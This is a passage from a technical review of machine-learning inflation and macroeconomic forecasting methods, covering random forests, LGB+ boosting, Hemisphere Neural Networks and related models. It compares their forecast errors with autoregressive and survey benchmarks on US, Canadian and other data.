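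At every horizon, the random forest had a lower RMSE than all three benchmarks in at least 63% of successive four-year spans. Its advantage was larger after 2000, when inflation became more volatile. In the 1990s, linear penalised regressions were slightly better at short horizons. The forest's advantage was also larger during recessions, which covered only 34 of the 312 test months, but those differences were not statistically significant. Medeiros and colleagues also tried boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. The forest had the lowest RMSE in 11 of 15 cases, tying in five of them with a regression on squares and products of the predictors.

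### More methods, more countries and data to 2022

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the exercise and confirmed its main findings for the original period. They then added many more machine-learning methods, applied both sets of methods to Canada and the United Kingdom, and extended the US test from January 2016 to October 2022.

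The random forest no longer stood out, as other methods matched it and were often more accurate. It did poorly in the pandemic and the inflation surge of 2020–2022, when some boosting methods and a stochastic-volatility model from the same family as UC-SV forecast better. Berben and colleagues report that the forest's advantage carried over to British inflation but much less to Canadian inflation.

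The ceiling on tree forecasts probably contributed to the failure after 2020, but it can't be the whole explanation, because boosted trees also give constant forecasts outside the range of their data, and some boosting methods did better. A forest also averages over many past months, most of them with low inflation, so it may react too little even to values within its range. The Canadian and British results cover less of the surge. The article's *README for data and replication* lists datasets for both countries from March 2022, before inflation peaked in either.

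Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) compared tree-based models with linear Phillips curves and neural networks on quarterly Indian data from 2000 to early 2023. The trees had clearly lower errors, both one step and several steps ahead. But in a study of Indian consumer prices by Das and Das, cited by Berben and colleagues, the forest was far more accurate than the alternatives only if the test included the pandemic. On earlier data, a simple time-series model was hard to beat. In the earlier Dutch test, nonlinear models such as the forest had no consistent advantage over linear ones.

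### Letting trees use straight lines

Since trees waste cuts on straight lines and stop at the edge of their data, an obvious repair is to give them linear terms. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, does this inside the groups. Each group gets a small linear regression in place of an average, so the whole model is a linear equation whose coefficients depend on the state of the economy:

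y(t) = X(t)·β(t) + e(t), with β(t) = F(S(t))

X contains a few predictors, such as lags of the target, S contains a large set of economic data, and F is a forest. In the example above, a single group with the equation 0.5 + 0.8·π(t) would forecast 8.5% for the new quarter. The autoregressive version of this forest almost always forecast better than the ordinary autoregression, and a version with a few factors predicted much of the rise in unemployment in 2008.

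The ability to forecast values outside the range of past data helped again in 2020. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) reports that some forests of this type forecast unprecedented falls in British hours worked, while simpler tree methods did not. These forests also avoided wrongly forecasting collapses in employment and house prices.

The drawback is that the researcher has to decide beforehand which variables enter the linear part. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, removes that decision by modifying boosting, with LightGBM as the starting point. Each step works as follows:

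1. Draw a random part of the past quarters and compute the current forecast errors for them.
2. Fit a small tree to those errors.
3. From a random subset of predictors, pick the one most correlated with the errors, and regress the errors on it.
4. Compare the two candidates on the past quarters left out of the draw. Add a fraction of the better one to the forecast and discard the other.

In the example, with a learning rate of 0.5, a tree with one cut would leave a squared error of 11.5 after the first step, and a linear term in current inflation would leave 6.7. The algorithm would therefore choose the linear term, and repeated steps would bring the forecast for the new quarter close to 8.5%. The quarters held out in step 4 all come before the forecast origin, so the comparison uses no future data. But the full sample has only about 250 quarters, so few are held out, and one unusual draw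 can lead to the wrong choice. An alternative version, LGBᴬ+, skips the comparison and adds one linear term each time it has added a set number of trees.

Goulet Coulombe first tested LGB+ on simulated data, where the true relationship is known. With 250 observations, noise twice as strong as the signal and a purely linear relationship, ordinary least squares had an R² of 0.32 on new data, compared with 0.27 for LGB+, 0.25 for a random forest and 0.22 for plain boosting. When the relationship was a mix of sine waves and logarithms, least squares had an R² of zero, and LGB+ did about as well as the forest (0.10 against 0.11). With 1,000 observations and a strong signal, plain boosting matched LGB+ on the linear relationship. The linear terms in LGB+ therefore matter most in samples about as short and noisy as macroeconomic ones.

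### LGB+ on US data, 2007–2019

The test on real data covers 51 quarters, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The models use FRED-QD, with lags, moving averages and factors. They are re-estimated every two years on a sample that starts in 1961 and grows over time. The table gives RMSEs relative to an AR(4) for forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead.

| Target | Random forest | Plain boosting (LightGBM) | LGB+ | LGBᴬ+ |
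|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 / 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.84 / 0.99 |
| Inflation | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.90 | 1.06 / 1.01 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.95 / 0.87 |
| GDP | 0.93 / 0.93 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 0.98 / 1.02 | 0.91 / 1.10 / 1.04 | 0.91 / 1.09 / 1.14 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.01 / 0.94 / 1.04 | 1.01 / 1.05 / 1.07 | 0.88 / 1.02 / 1.07 |
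| Housing starts | 1.02 / 1.03 / 1.00 | 1.08 / 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.97 / 1.04 / 1.05 | 1.00 / 1.04 / 1.02 |
| Term spread (change) | 0.96 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 1.06 / 1.16 / 1.02 | 1.06 / 1.05 / 1.21 | 1.00 / 0.89 / 1.30 |

The largest gain is for unemployment one quarter ahead, where LGB+ had an RMSE 33% below the autoregression's, compared with 14% below for plain boosting. Most of that gain came from the linear part, especially from past unemployment. New claims for unemployment benefit also entered linearly, which makes sense because people file claims shortly before the survey counts them as unemployed. LGBᴬ+ forecast that unemployment would rise by 0.98 points in the second quarter of 2009, and it rose by 1.03. The forecast drew most heavily on the preceding year, and after that on the recession of 1974–75.

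The test covers 51 quarters and only one deep recession, so it is unclear how much of this gain would recur. A method that closely followed the rise in unemployment in 2008–09 would look good because of those quarters alone. From 2022 on, the same method did worse than the AR(4) on unemployment.

Elsewhere the gains were small or absent. For housing starts, LGB+ beat the AR(4) by 3% at one quarter but did worse at two and four. Goulet Coulombe writes that the hybrid approach consistently beats plain boosting, which fits the one-quarter results but not those at longer horizons. At four quarters, LGB+ had a higher RMSE than plain boosting for all six targets. The plain random forest was the steadiest of the four methods, never more than 3% worse than the autoregression. For inflation, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had a lower RMSE than any tree method at all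 three horizons (0.86, 0.76 and 0.80).

### Trees against ARIMA in Canada

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) tests tree models on forecasts of Canadian year-over-year inflation from September 2020 onward, using data from January 2012 to April 2026. The main benchmark is ARIMA, an autoregression with moving-average terms, fitted to the change in inflation. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts inflation and unemployment together. The trees use twelve lags of both inflation and unemployment, plus the calendar month. Agyekum refits all four models every month on an expanding window.

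| Months ahead | ARIMA | VAR | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.570 | 1.123 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.282 | 1.300 | 1.156 |
| 6 | 1.783 | 2.147 | 1.315 | 1.294 |
| 12 | 3.320 | 4.057 | 1.069 | 0.943 |

ARIMA forecast inflation more accurately than the random forest at one month because two consecutive year-over-year rates share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes. Next month's rate is therefore close to this month's, and a linear equation captures that relationship almost perfectly. A tree has to approximate it in steps, and the trees had no steps for the higher rates when inflation rose above its earlier range. During the surge of 2021 to mid-2023, the forest's one-month RMSE was 1.48 percentage points, against 0.58 for ARIMA.

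The trees' win at twelve months is much harder to accept at face value, partly because the ARIMA benchmark is very weak there. Inflation averaged 2.29% over the full sample, with a standard deviation of 1.61 points. The test has 45 twelve-month forecasts, and on any 45 months of the sample, always forecasting 2%, the Bank of Canada's target, would have given an RMSE below 3.2. ARIMA's was 3.32. An ARIMA fitted to changes has no average level to return to, and this one probably projected the surge forward.

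The other reason is that the forest's own error was lower at twelve months than at one. Canadian inflation peaked at 8.1% in 2022. A forest fitted a year earlier could not have forecast anything near that, because its sample contained no such outcome. The forest's squared errors over the 45 forecasts total about 51, and three misses of four percentage points would account for 48 of that. Either few of the 45 forecasts cover the climb in inflation, or some fits used training pairs whose outcomes came after the forecast origin. Agyekum states that each fit used only data available at the time, but does not describe how such pairs were excluded at the longer horizons.

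At three months, XGBoost is also significantly more accurate than ARIMA in a Diebold–Mariano test (p = 0.010) despite having a higher RMSE. These results cannot both be right if the test uses squared-error loss on the same months. At six months, both tree methods beat ARIMA in the tests and on RMSE, so this is the better-supported part of the case for trees at longer horizons.

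## Neural networks as forecasters

A neural network can forecast values outside the range of its sample, which a tree cannot do. It consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Researchers mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

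In a feed-forward network the neurons form layers, and the data pass through them in one direction:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁·x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂·h₁ + b₂)

f = w·h₂ + c

Here x holds the predictors, h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two hidden layers, and W₁, W₂, b₁, b₂, w and c are the parameters. A very small network with the output gap g as its only predictor and three hidden neurons might give this inflation forecast:

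f = 2 − 0.1·max(0, −g) + 0.2·max(0, g) + 0.8·max(0, g − 2)

The forecast is 1.8% at a gap of −2, 2.2% at a gap of 1 and 3.4% at a gap of 3. This Phillips curve is almost flat until the gap passes 2, and steep after that. At a gap of 6, the forecast would be 6.4%, even if no past quarter had a gap above 3. But the slope of the steep part would then depend on a handful of quarters with gaps between 2 and 3, and any error in that slope would cause a larger forecast error the further the gap rose above 3.

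### Training without overfitting

Training starts from small random parameters. At each step, the software computes the squared error on the estimation sample and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. If training continued long enough, a large network would fit the sample's noise as well as its pattern. Forecasters mainly use early stopping, dropout and averaging to prevent that.

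Early stopping means setting aside part of the sample, tracking the error on it during training, and keeping the parameters from the step at which that error was lowest. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model with uncorrelated predictors and coefficients that start at zero. After k steps, each coefficient equals

β(k) = [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ]·β̂

where β̂ is the least-squares coefficient, η is the learning rate and λ is the variance of the predictor. If ηλ is 0.1 for one predictor and 0.001 for another, 50 steps bring the first coefficient to 99.5% of its least-squares value and the second to only 5%. Stopping early therefore shrinks coefficients much as ridge regression does, and shrinks them most where the data contain little variation.

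Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons, often 20%, at each training step. This keeps neurons from learning to correct for the quirks of particular other neurons, so the network's forecast has to draw on many neurons. All neurons are active when the network forecasts.

Two networks with the same design but different random starting values will give different forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of several dozen such networks removes much of this variation, for the same reason that averaging trees does in a random forest.

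### More parameters than observations

Goulet Coulombe's inflation network has more than two million parameters. Connecting one layer of 400 neurons to the next takes 400 × 400 + 400 = 160,400 of them. The estimation sample has 234 quarters if it runs from the third quarter of 1961 to the end of 2019. Carriero and colleagues' linear models, described earlier, had their largest forecast errors when the number of parameters roughly equalled the number of observations, and smaller errors when parameters far outnumbered observations.

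A model that fits its sample exactly can make extreme forecasts. Suppose the sample is a single quarter in which inflation was 2 points above its average and the only predictor had a value of 0.1. An exact fit needs a coefficient of 20. If the predictor later has an ordinary value of 1, the forecast is 20 points above average.

Now suppose there are 100 predictors, each equal to +1 or −1. Many sets of coefficients fit the quarter exactly, and gradual training from zero finds the smallest set, in which every coefficient is +0.02 or −0.02. If the predictors in a later quarter are unrelated to those in the first, the forecast will usually be within a few tenths of a point of average inflation. If 80 of the 100 have the same sign as before, the forecast is 1.2 points above average. With so many predictors, noise in the first quarter does little harm to later forecasts, and a similar quarter still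 gets a similar forecast.

A real network is nonlinear, so this is only an analogy. Early stopping ends training before an exact fit, which makes the network much less flexible than its parameter count suggests. A large network won't necessarily forecast better than a small linear model, but its size doesn't rule that out.

### Plain and pre-trained networks against an autoregression

The LGB+ study, which supplied the earlier comparison of tree methods, also tested a feed-forward network with three hidden layers of 400 neurons. Goulet Coulombe compared it with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial data tables. TabPFN takes the economic sample as input and produces a forecast without further training. The table gives both models' RMSE relative to an AR(4) at horizons of one, two and four quarters.

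| Target | Plain network, 2007–2019 | TabPFN, 2007–2019 | Plain network, 2021/22–2025 | TabPFN, 2021/22–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.72 | 1.41 / 1.29 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 1.22 / 1.08 |
| GDP | 0.89 / 1.08 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.99 / 0.92 | 1.14 / 1.28 / 0.60 | 1.02 / 1.06 / 0.53 |
| Industrial production | 0.99 / 0.91 / 1.00 | 1.12 / 1.03 / 1.01 | 1.61 / 1.41 / 1.13 | 1.37 / 1.85 / 1.32 |
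| Housing starts | 1.12 / 1.11 / 1.04 | 1.03 / 1.02 / 0.98 | 1.13 / 1.39 / 1.39 | 1.11 / 0.97 / 1.10 |
| Term spread (change) | 1.20 / 0.95 / 1.08 | 1.05 / 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 1.14 |

In the earlier period, the plain network beat the autoregression in 8 of 15 cases and TabPFN in 9. In the later period, each beat it in only 5. The later test has just 13 quarters for unemployment, GDP and industrial production and 17 for the other two targets, so its ratios are much less precise. The most impressive result in the earlier period was for TabPFN's forecasts of unemployment a year ahead, which had an RMSE 28% below the autoregression's, but this advantage disappeared in the later period.

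### Recurrent networks

A feed-forward network takes a fixed number of lags, all at once. A recurrent network processes the periods in order and updates a running summary of the past, called the state. One of the simple benchmarks already works this way. The constant-variance version of UC-SV, written earlier as a weighted average of all past inflation, is the same as

f(t) = θ·f(t−1) + (1 − θ)·π(t)

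where f is both the state and the forecast, and θ stays fixed. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most common recurrent design, the weight on the old state is a "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes every period from the latest data and its previous output. With monthly data and a gate that stays at 0.9, 28% of a shock remains after a year. If the gate moves closer to 1 in some periods, shocks last longer.

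In principle, recurrent networks suit long horizons because they can use a long stretch of history without a separate parameter for every lag. In *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks*, Paranhos (2021) found some support for this in US inflation data, where recurrent networks forecast better than a feed-forward network and the usual benchmarks one and two years ahead.

In *Nonlinear inflation forecasting with recurrent neural networks* (2023), Anna Almosova and Niek Andresen forecast monthly US inflation with an LSTM that used only past inflation. It was slightly more accurate than an autoregression and a feed-forward network, but only about as accurate as an autoregression with seasonal terms. A linear model with the right lags could therefore achieve much of the LSTM's gain.

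### The Hemisphere Neural Network

Economists have mostly borrowed network designs from image and language processing, which Goulet Coulombe argues is one reason for their modest results. The Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN) instead takes its structure from the Phillips curve. It starts from the forecasting equation given at the beginning, in which future inflation depends on expected inflation, the output gap and commodity prices.

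HNN has a separate sub-network, or hemisphere, for each of these terms, with expectations divided into a long-run and a short-run part. The forecast is the sum of the four outputs:

f(t+s) = h_LR + h_SR + h_g + h_c

| Hemisphere | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations (h_LR) | The date only |
| Short-run expectations (h_SR) | Inflation forecasts from professional forecasters and the University of Michigan's consumer survey, past inflation, other price indexes, the date |
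| Real activity (h_g) | Labour market, industrial production and national accounts series, the date |
| Commodities (h_c) | Oil, gas and metals prices, the date |

Each economic series enters the network as four lags and as averages over two, four and eight quarters. With the averages included, early stopping pulls the weights on neighbouring lags towards each other instead of pulling each of them towards zero, which makes more sense for series that move smoothly.

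The main restriction is that the groups can't interact, so an oil shock adds the same amount to the forecast whether or not firms are short of workers. This makes the network less able to fit noise and lets an economist see how much each group contributes to a forecast. A researcher can test whether the restriction makes forecasts worse by training an ordinary network on the same inputs and comparing the errors.

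### Separating the gap from its coefficient

HNN estimates the contribution of real activity to inflation, γ·g, but not the coefficient γ or the gap g separately. A contribution of 1.2 points could come from a gap of 4 and a coefficient of 0.3, or from a gap of 2 and a coefficient of 0.6. The factorised version, HNN-F, separates them by assuming that the coefficient depends only on the date and the gap only on the economic data.

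f(t+s) = h_LR(t) + θ(t)·E(x) + γ(t)·g(x) + ζ(t)·c(x)

Each of these functions is a separate network. Taking absolute values keeps the coefficients θ, γ and ζ from being negative, so a positive gap can't lower the forecast. The scale of the gap is still arbitrary, so Goulet Coulombe sets its standard deviation equal to that of the output gap published by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

Because γ varies only with time, the gap absorbs the effect if inflation responds more strongly to demand when the economy is already overheated. A very large HNN-F gap can therefore mean either that the economy is unusually tight or that an ordinary degree of tightness has begun to affect inflation more strongly.

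### How HNN is trained

The basic HNN has five layers of 400 neurons in each hemisphere, and the hemispheres share the parameters of their nonlinear layers. HNN-F uses three layers of 400 neurons for the gap and the other economic components, and three layers of 100 for the coefficients. The procedure for one forecast origin is:

1. Standardise each predictor to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For HNN-F, also divide it by the square root of the number of variables in its hemisphere. Otherwise the activity group, which may have 40 times as many inputs as the commodity group, would start with much more influence.
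2. Cut the estimation sample into blocks of six consecutive quarters. Put a random 85% of the data into estimation and hold out the other 15%.
3. Start from random parameters and train for at most 500 steps, with a dropout rate of 0.2. Each step uses all the estimation quarters.
4. Stop where the error on the held-out blocks is lowest.
5. Repeat with 50 random splits and average the 50 forecasts.

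With 234 quarters, each split holds out only about six blocks. A split that holds out the oil shocks of the 1970s will favour a different stopping point from one that holds out the calm 1990s, which is a good reason to average over 50 splits. Neighbouring quarters share lags and moving averages, so if single quarters were held out at random, the held-out error would be misleadingly low and training would run too long. Blocks of six quarters reduce this overlap but don't remove it, because the longest moving average covers eight quarters.

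A network of this size can still fit the quarters it was trained on much better than new ones. To study the components in past quarters, Goulet Coulombe therefore trained 300 networks and computed each quarter's values using only the networks whose training data excluded that quarter.

### The forecast test to 2021

The January 2022 draft reports a test on headline and core CPI inflation one quarter ahead and on average headline inflation over the next four quarters. According to the draft's text, the test runs from the first quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2021, but the caption of its results chart gives the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2021. The estimation window expands over time, and Goulet Coulombe retrained the networks once a year.

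The benchmarks were:

- an AR(4), the reference for the relative errors
- the one-year mean and the ten-year mean
- a Phillips curve with two lags of inflation and the CBO's output gap, estimated on the last 15 years
- the same Phillips curve with oil prices and survey expectations added
- the bounded model of Chan, Koop and Potter, whose gap comes from unemployment
- an ordinary feed-forward network with the same settings as HNN
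- a random forest.

The network and the forest had exactly the same inputs as HNN. HNN's forecasts were far too low in 2020. Excluding that year, its RMSE was between 10% and 25% lower than the AR(4)'s across the three targets, and HNN-F was about as accurate as HNN. The models that came closest to them were the ten-year mean, the Phillips curve with survey expectations and, in some cases, the random forest.

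A ten-year mean needs no training, so its strong performance weakens the case for a network with two million parameters. Inflation stayed close to 2% for most of the test, which favored the ten-year mean. The networks and the mean differed most in 2021. The networks' forecasts of average inflation over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2021 averaged about 4%. The Phillips curve with survey expectations forecast 2.5%, and the bounded model forecast less than the Federal Reserve's 2% target. A ten-year mean changes little in a single year, so it did not predict the surge.

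The unemployment-based models failed in 2021 because unemployment was still above its estimated normal rate, so their gap pushed forecasts down. Goulet Coulombe measured how much HNN's gap depended on each series by shuffling the series' values and recording how far the gap moved. Average weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies mattered most, while GDP and the unemployment rate hardly mattered. Vacancies were rising to record levels in 2021. Among the inputs to short-run expectations, the Michigan consumer survey mattered most.

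The ordinary network also forecast higher inflation in 2021, but its forecasts were erratic, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. This supports the use of hemispheres, but the evidence covers only a few quarters.

HNN's explanation of the surge is less stable than its forecasts. The January 2022 draft attributes the rise first to a sudden jump in the expectations component and then to a large positive gap. In the 2025 journal version, Goulet Coulombe attributes it to a large positive gap that opened in late 2020. The difference matters to a central bank because a rise in expected inflation is usually harder to reverse than a temporary shortage of workers.

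### HNN's forecasts after the first draft

Goulet Coulombe wrote the first draft in October 2021, when nearly all the inflation figures in the test were already known. Each forecast uses only earlier data, but the network's design, including its groups and layers, dates from after the surge began. Forecasts for later quarters are therefore a better test.

*Forecasting and Understanding US Inflation with Artificial Intelligence* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) extended the exercise to mid-2022. For the second quarter of 2022, HNN forecast annualised inflation of 6.7% and HNN-F, the factorised version, forecast 6%, both close to the median professional forecast. Actual inflation was about 10%, as the war in Ukraine pushed up energy costs. For the third quarter, HNN-F forecast 5.5%, one point above the professional median, and HNN's forecast was much higher. Actual inflation was about 5.5%.

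The LGB+ study of May 2026 gives a longer record. The table shows RMSEs for inflation forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead, relative to an AR(4). Kernel ridge regression is a nonlinear version of ridge regression that bases its forecast on how closely the present resembles each past quarter.

| Method | 2007–2019 | 2021–early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HNN | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.94 / 1.24 |
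| Random forest | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.90 | 1.18 / 1.16 / 1.22 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.03 / 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.70 / 0.76 |
| TabPFN | 1.02 / 0.95 / 1.12 | 1.16 / 0.92 / 1.01 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.86 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 1.59 / 1.29 / 1.00 |

HNN's lead of 11% to 16% over the autoregression in the earlier period did not depend on the surge of 2021, because that period ends before the pandemic. The result is solid, although the professional forecasters were more accurate at every horizon. In the later period, HNN kept a small lead over the autoregression at one and two quarters but did 24% worse at four. Kernel ridge regression, unremarkable before the pandemic, was the best method at every horizon in this period.

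The test for 2021–2025 has only 17 quarters, and four of them fall in the year Goulet Coulombe designed the network. HNN may have forecast poorly four quarters ahead because vacancies stayed high through much of 2022 and 2023 while inflation fell. A forecast that rises with vacancies would have been too high for several quarters in a row.

Other researchers have built networks around the Phillips curve. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Model for Inflation Forecasting* (Proner, 2023) trains one network to forecast inflation and unemployment together and reports significant gains over both traditional benchmarks and other machine-learning methods. *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks* (Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber, 2023) uses a network with separate parts, called hemispheres, for the forecast and its likely error, so it produces a range of outcomes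 as well as a central value.

### A network for trend inflation

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, puts a network inside a model much like UC-SV. In UC-SV, the trend moves because of shocks that nobody observes. Here, economic indicators move it:

π(t) = φ₁·π(t−1) + … + φₚ·π(t−p) + (1 − φ₁ − … − φₚ)·T(t) + σ(t)·e(t)

T(t) = θ·T(t−1) + (1 − θ)·n(x(t))

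T is trend inflation, x(t) holds 122 monthly series from FRED-MD, and n is the network that turns them into a single number. The size of the surprises, σ, can be fixed or vary over time. The first equation is an autoregression whose long-run mean is T. This addresses the main weakness of autoregressions for inflation, which is that their mean adjusts too slowly.

Montes-Galdón trains the model with two objectives. Fitting current inflation gives a current trend, while minimising errors in forecasting inflation over the next 12 months gives a forward-looking trend. The two trends follow the same broad path in data from 1970 to 2025, but their peaks after the pandemic came at different times. The forward-looking one was highest in March 2021, and the current one took another eight to twelve months to reach its high point. For both trends, Montes-Galdón compares a network that uses the indicators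 of one month at a time with one that also gives weight to past months with similar conditions.

Montes-Galdón tested the forecasts by re-estimating the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Both trends gave more accurate forecasts than UC-SV and a random walk, one month ahead and over the next twelve months, and were about as accurate as an autoregression. But the forward-looking trend was the most accurate of the methods compared at forecasting the range of likely outcomes over the next year.

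The model did best at the start of the surge. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of about 2% over the following year, while the forward-looking trend pointed to nearly 4%. Inflation turned out to be 7.3%. The professionals then anticipated the fall in inflation earlier than the model did. Montes-Galdón explains that tight labour markets coincided with rising inflation in the 2021 data, and that the re-estimated model still reflected that relationship in 2022, when it was weaker.

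The 36 monthly origins all come from one rise and fall of inflation, and consecutive twelve-month forecasts overlap heavily. The test therefore offers little evidence on how the model would do in calmer years. It also doesn't show what drove the forward-looking trend, because the two networks give different explanations and their forecast accuracy did not differ significantly at the 5% level. The network that uses one month at a time attributes most of the rise to real activity and employment, while the network that compares months attributes it mainly to the growth of money and credit in 2020.

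## Giving both sides the same information

Most of the forests and networks described so far had many more series to draw on than the autoregressions they beat, so part of their lead may come from the data. Researchers separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm with a crossed design, which needs at least four models:

| Information | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own past | Autoregression | Forest, kernel method or network on the same lags |
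| The same lags plus many other series | Factor model, ridge or lasso | Forest, kernel method or network on everything |

Models in the same column differ only in the information they use, and models in the same row differ only in their algorithm. Comparing a 248-series network (bottom right) with an AR(4) (top left) changes both the information and the algorithm.

### Linear models for many predictors

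One way to keep a linear model with many predictors from overfitting is to compress the series first. The factor-augmented autoregression does this in two steps:

X(t) = Λ·F(t) + u(t)

y(t+h) = c + ρ₁·y(t) + … + β₁·F(t) + … + e(t+h)

Here y is the target, X holds the many series, F holds a few common factors and Λ measures how strongly each series follows each factor. Economists usually estimate F by principal components. The first component is whichever weighted sum of the standardised series varies most, and the second is whichever varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Employment, production and sales tend to rise and fall together, so a few components can summarise a large panel.

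The other way is to keep every series but penalise large coefficients. The model minimises

Σ [y(t+h) − Z(t)·β]² + λ·Σ [α·|βₖ| + (1 − α)·βₖ²]

where Z holds the predictors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting α = 0 gives ridge regression, α = 1 gives lasso, and anything in between is an elastic net. With a single predictor whose squared values sum to one, and λ = 1, the coefficients change as follows:

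| Least squares | Ridge | Elastic net (α = 0.5) | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ridge halves both coefficients, while lasso subtracts 0.5 from each and drops the weaker predictor. If two series are almost identical, ridge gives them similar weights, but lasso tends to keep one and may switch to the other when a few observations change. Chi and colleagues cite earlier work in which lasso forecast about as well as ridge but its choice of predictors was unstable.

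Ridge regression is closely related to the factor model. If two standardised series have a correlation of 0.9, their common movement has a variance of 1.9 and their difference has a variance of 0.1. A ridge penalty of 0.5 per observation keeps 1.9 / 2.4 = 79% of the least-squares coefficient on the common movement and 0.1 / 0.6 = 17% of the coefficient on the difference. A one-factor model keeps all of the first coefficient and none of the second.

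### Forty-six models on US data, 1980–2017

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues ran the fullest crossed test in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020; journal version 2022). They forecast monthly US industrial production, unemployment, CPI inflation, housing starts and the term spread (the gap between a ten-year Treasury yield and the Federal Reserve's policy rate) at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. They used 134 FRED-MD series starting in 1960 and tested the forecasts on the 456 months from 1980 to 2017.

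Their 46 models differ in how much data they use and in four features:

- Nonlinearity: kernel ridge regression or a random forest in place of a linear equation.
- Regularisation: ridge, lasso or elastic net in place of the factor model.
- Tuning: two statistical criteria and two forms of cross-validation, which scores settings on held-out data.
- Loss function: the errors that fitting tries to reduce. Support vector regression ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, while the other models penalise squared errors.

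The table gives RMSEs at the 12-month horizon relative to an autoregression that uses a different tuning rule. All six models use the same form of cross-validation, so they differ only in information and algorithm.

| Target | Own past: linear | Own past: kernel ridge | Own past: forest | With factors: linear | With factors: kernel ridge | With factors: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
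| Unemployment | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Housing starts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For inflation, the forest with factors and the linear factor model both had errors 12% below the autoregression's. Comparing only the forest with the autoregression would have made a gain from the data look like a gain from the algorithm. Kernel ridge regression had the lowest error of all when it used only past inflation, and adding the factors made it much worse. For housing starts, neither the factors nor the forest helped on its own, but together they cut the error by 9%.

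These patterns can change with the horizon. At nine months, the linear factor model forecast inflation slightly less accurately than the autoregression (a ratio of 1.03), while the forest with factors had a ratio of 0.85.

### Regressing accuracy on the features

To average over so many cases, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues turned each squared error into a share of the target's variance and regressed it on the features of the model:

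R²(t,h,v,m) = 1 − e(t,h,v,m)² / V(v,h)

R²(t,h,v,m) = a·D(m) + φ(t,v,h) + error

Here m is the model, v the target variable, and V the target's variance over the test period. D is 1 for models with a given feature and 0 for otherwise matching models without it. φ captures whatever made a given month hard to forecast for every model. Suppose V is 4, and in one month a linear model misses by 2 points and the matching nonlinear model by 1. Their R² values for that month are 0 and 0.75, so the difference is 0.75, and a is the average of such differences. With only two models, one target and one horizon, testing whether a is zero is equivalent to a Diebold–Mariano test.

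Nonlinearity had the largest effect. It raised R² by up to 23 percentage points and improved forecasts in nearly all cases, especially at longer horizons. With many predictors, random forests and kernel ridge regression improved forecasts by about the same amount, except for inflation. When the models used only the target's past values, kernel ridge regression improved forecasts of every variable, but random forests helped only for inflation and industrial production.

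Extra data also helped more at longer horizons, and especially in recessions. One month ahead, a linear factor model's RMSE for unemployment was 6% below the autoregression's over the whole test period and 31% below in recession months.

The penalised regressions did no better on average than the factor model, and choosing a sparse model, which drops most predictors, lowered R² by up to 20 points. The alternative loss function usually made forecasts worse, mostly in recessions. Support vector regression did well in some cases, but kernel ridge regression, which uses the same nonlinear functions with squared errors, usually did slightly better.

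The main results held for quarterly US data and for Canada, though the gain from nonlinearity was smaller there. They also held with absolute instead of squared errors, except that the advantage of nonlinear models using only the target's past was not robust. That advantage may therefore have come from avoiding a few very large errors.

### When nonlinearity helped

The researchers then let the gain from nonlinearity depend on economic conditions when each forecast was made. For models with many predictors, the average gain was 13 points of R², and each standard deviation of extra macroeconomic uncertainty added 35. Taken literally, the regression implies a gain of 48 points when uncertainty is one standard deviation above average and a loss of 21 when it is one below. Gains were also larger when financial conditions were tight or house prices were falling. In the last 20 years of the sample,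 the effect of uncertainty fell to about 10 points, while the effect of financial conditions rose to 20.

Despite this link with uncertainty, nonlinearity helped more in expansions than in recessions. The two results may be compatible, because uncertainty refers to the month when the forecast was made and recession to the month being forecast. A year-ahead forecast made during a crisis will often cover the recovery.

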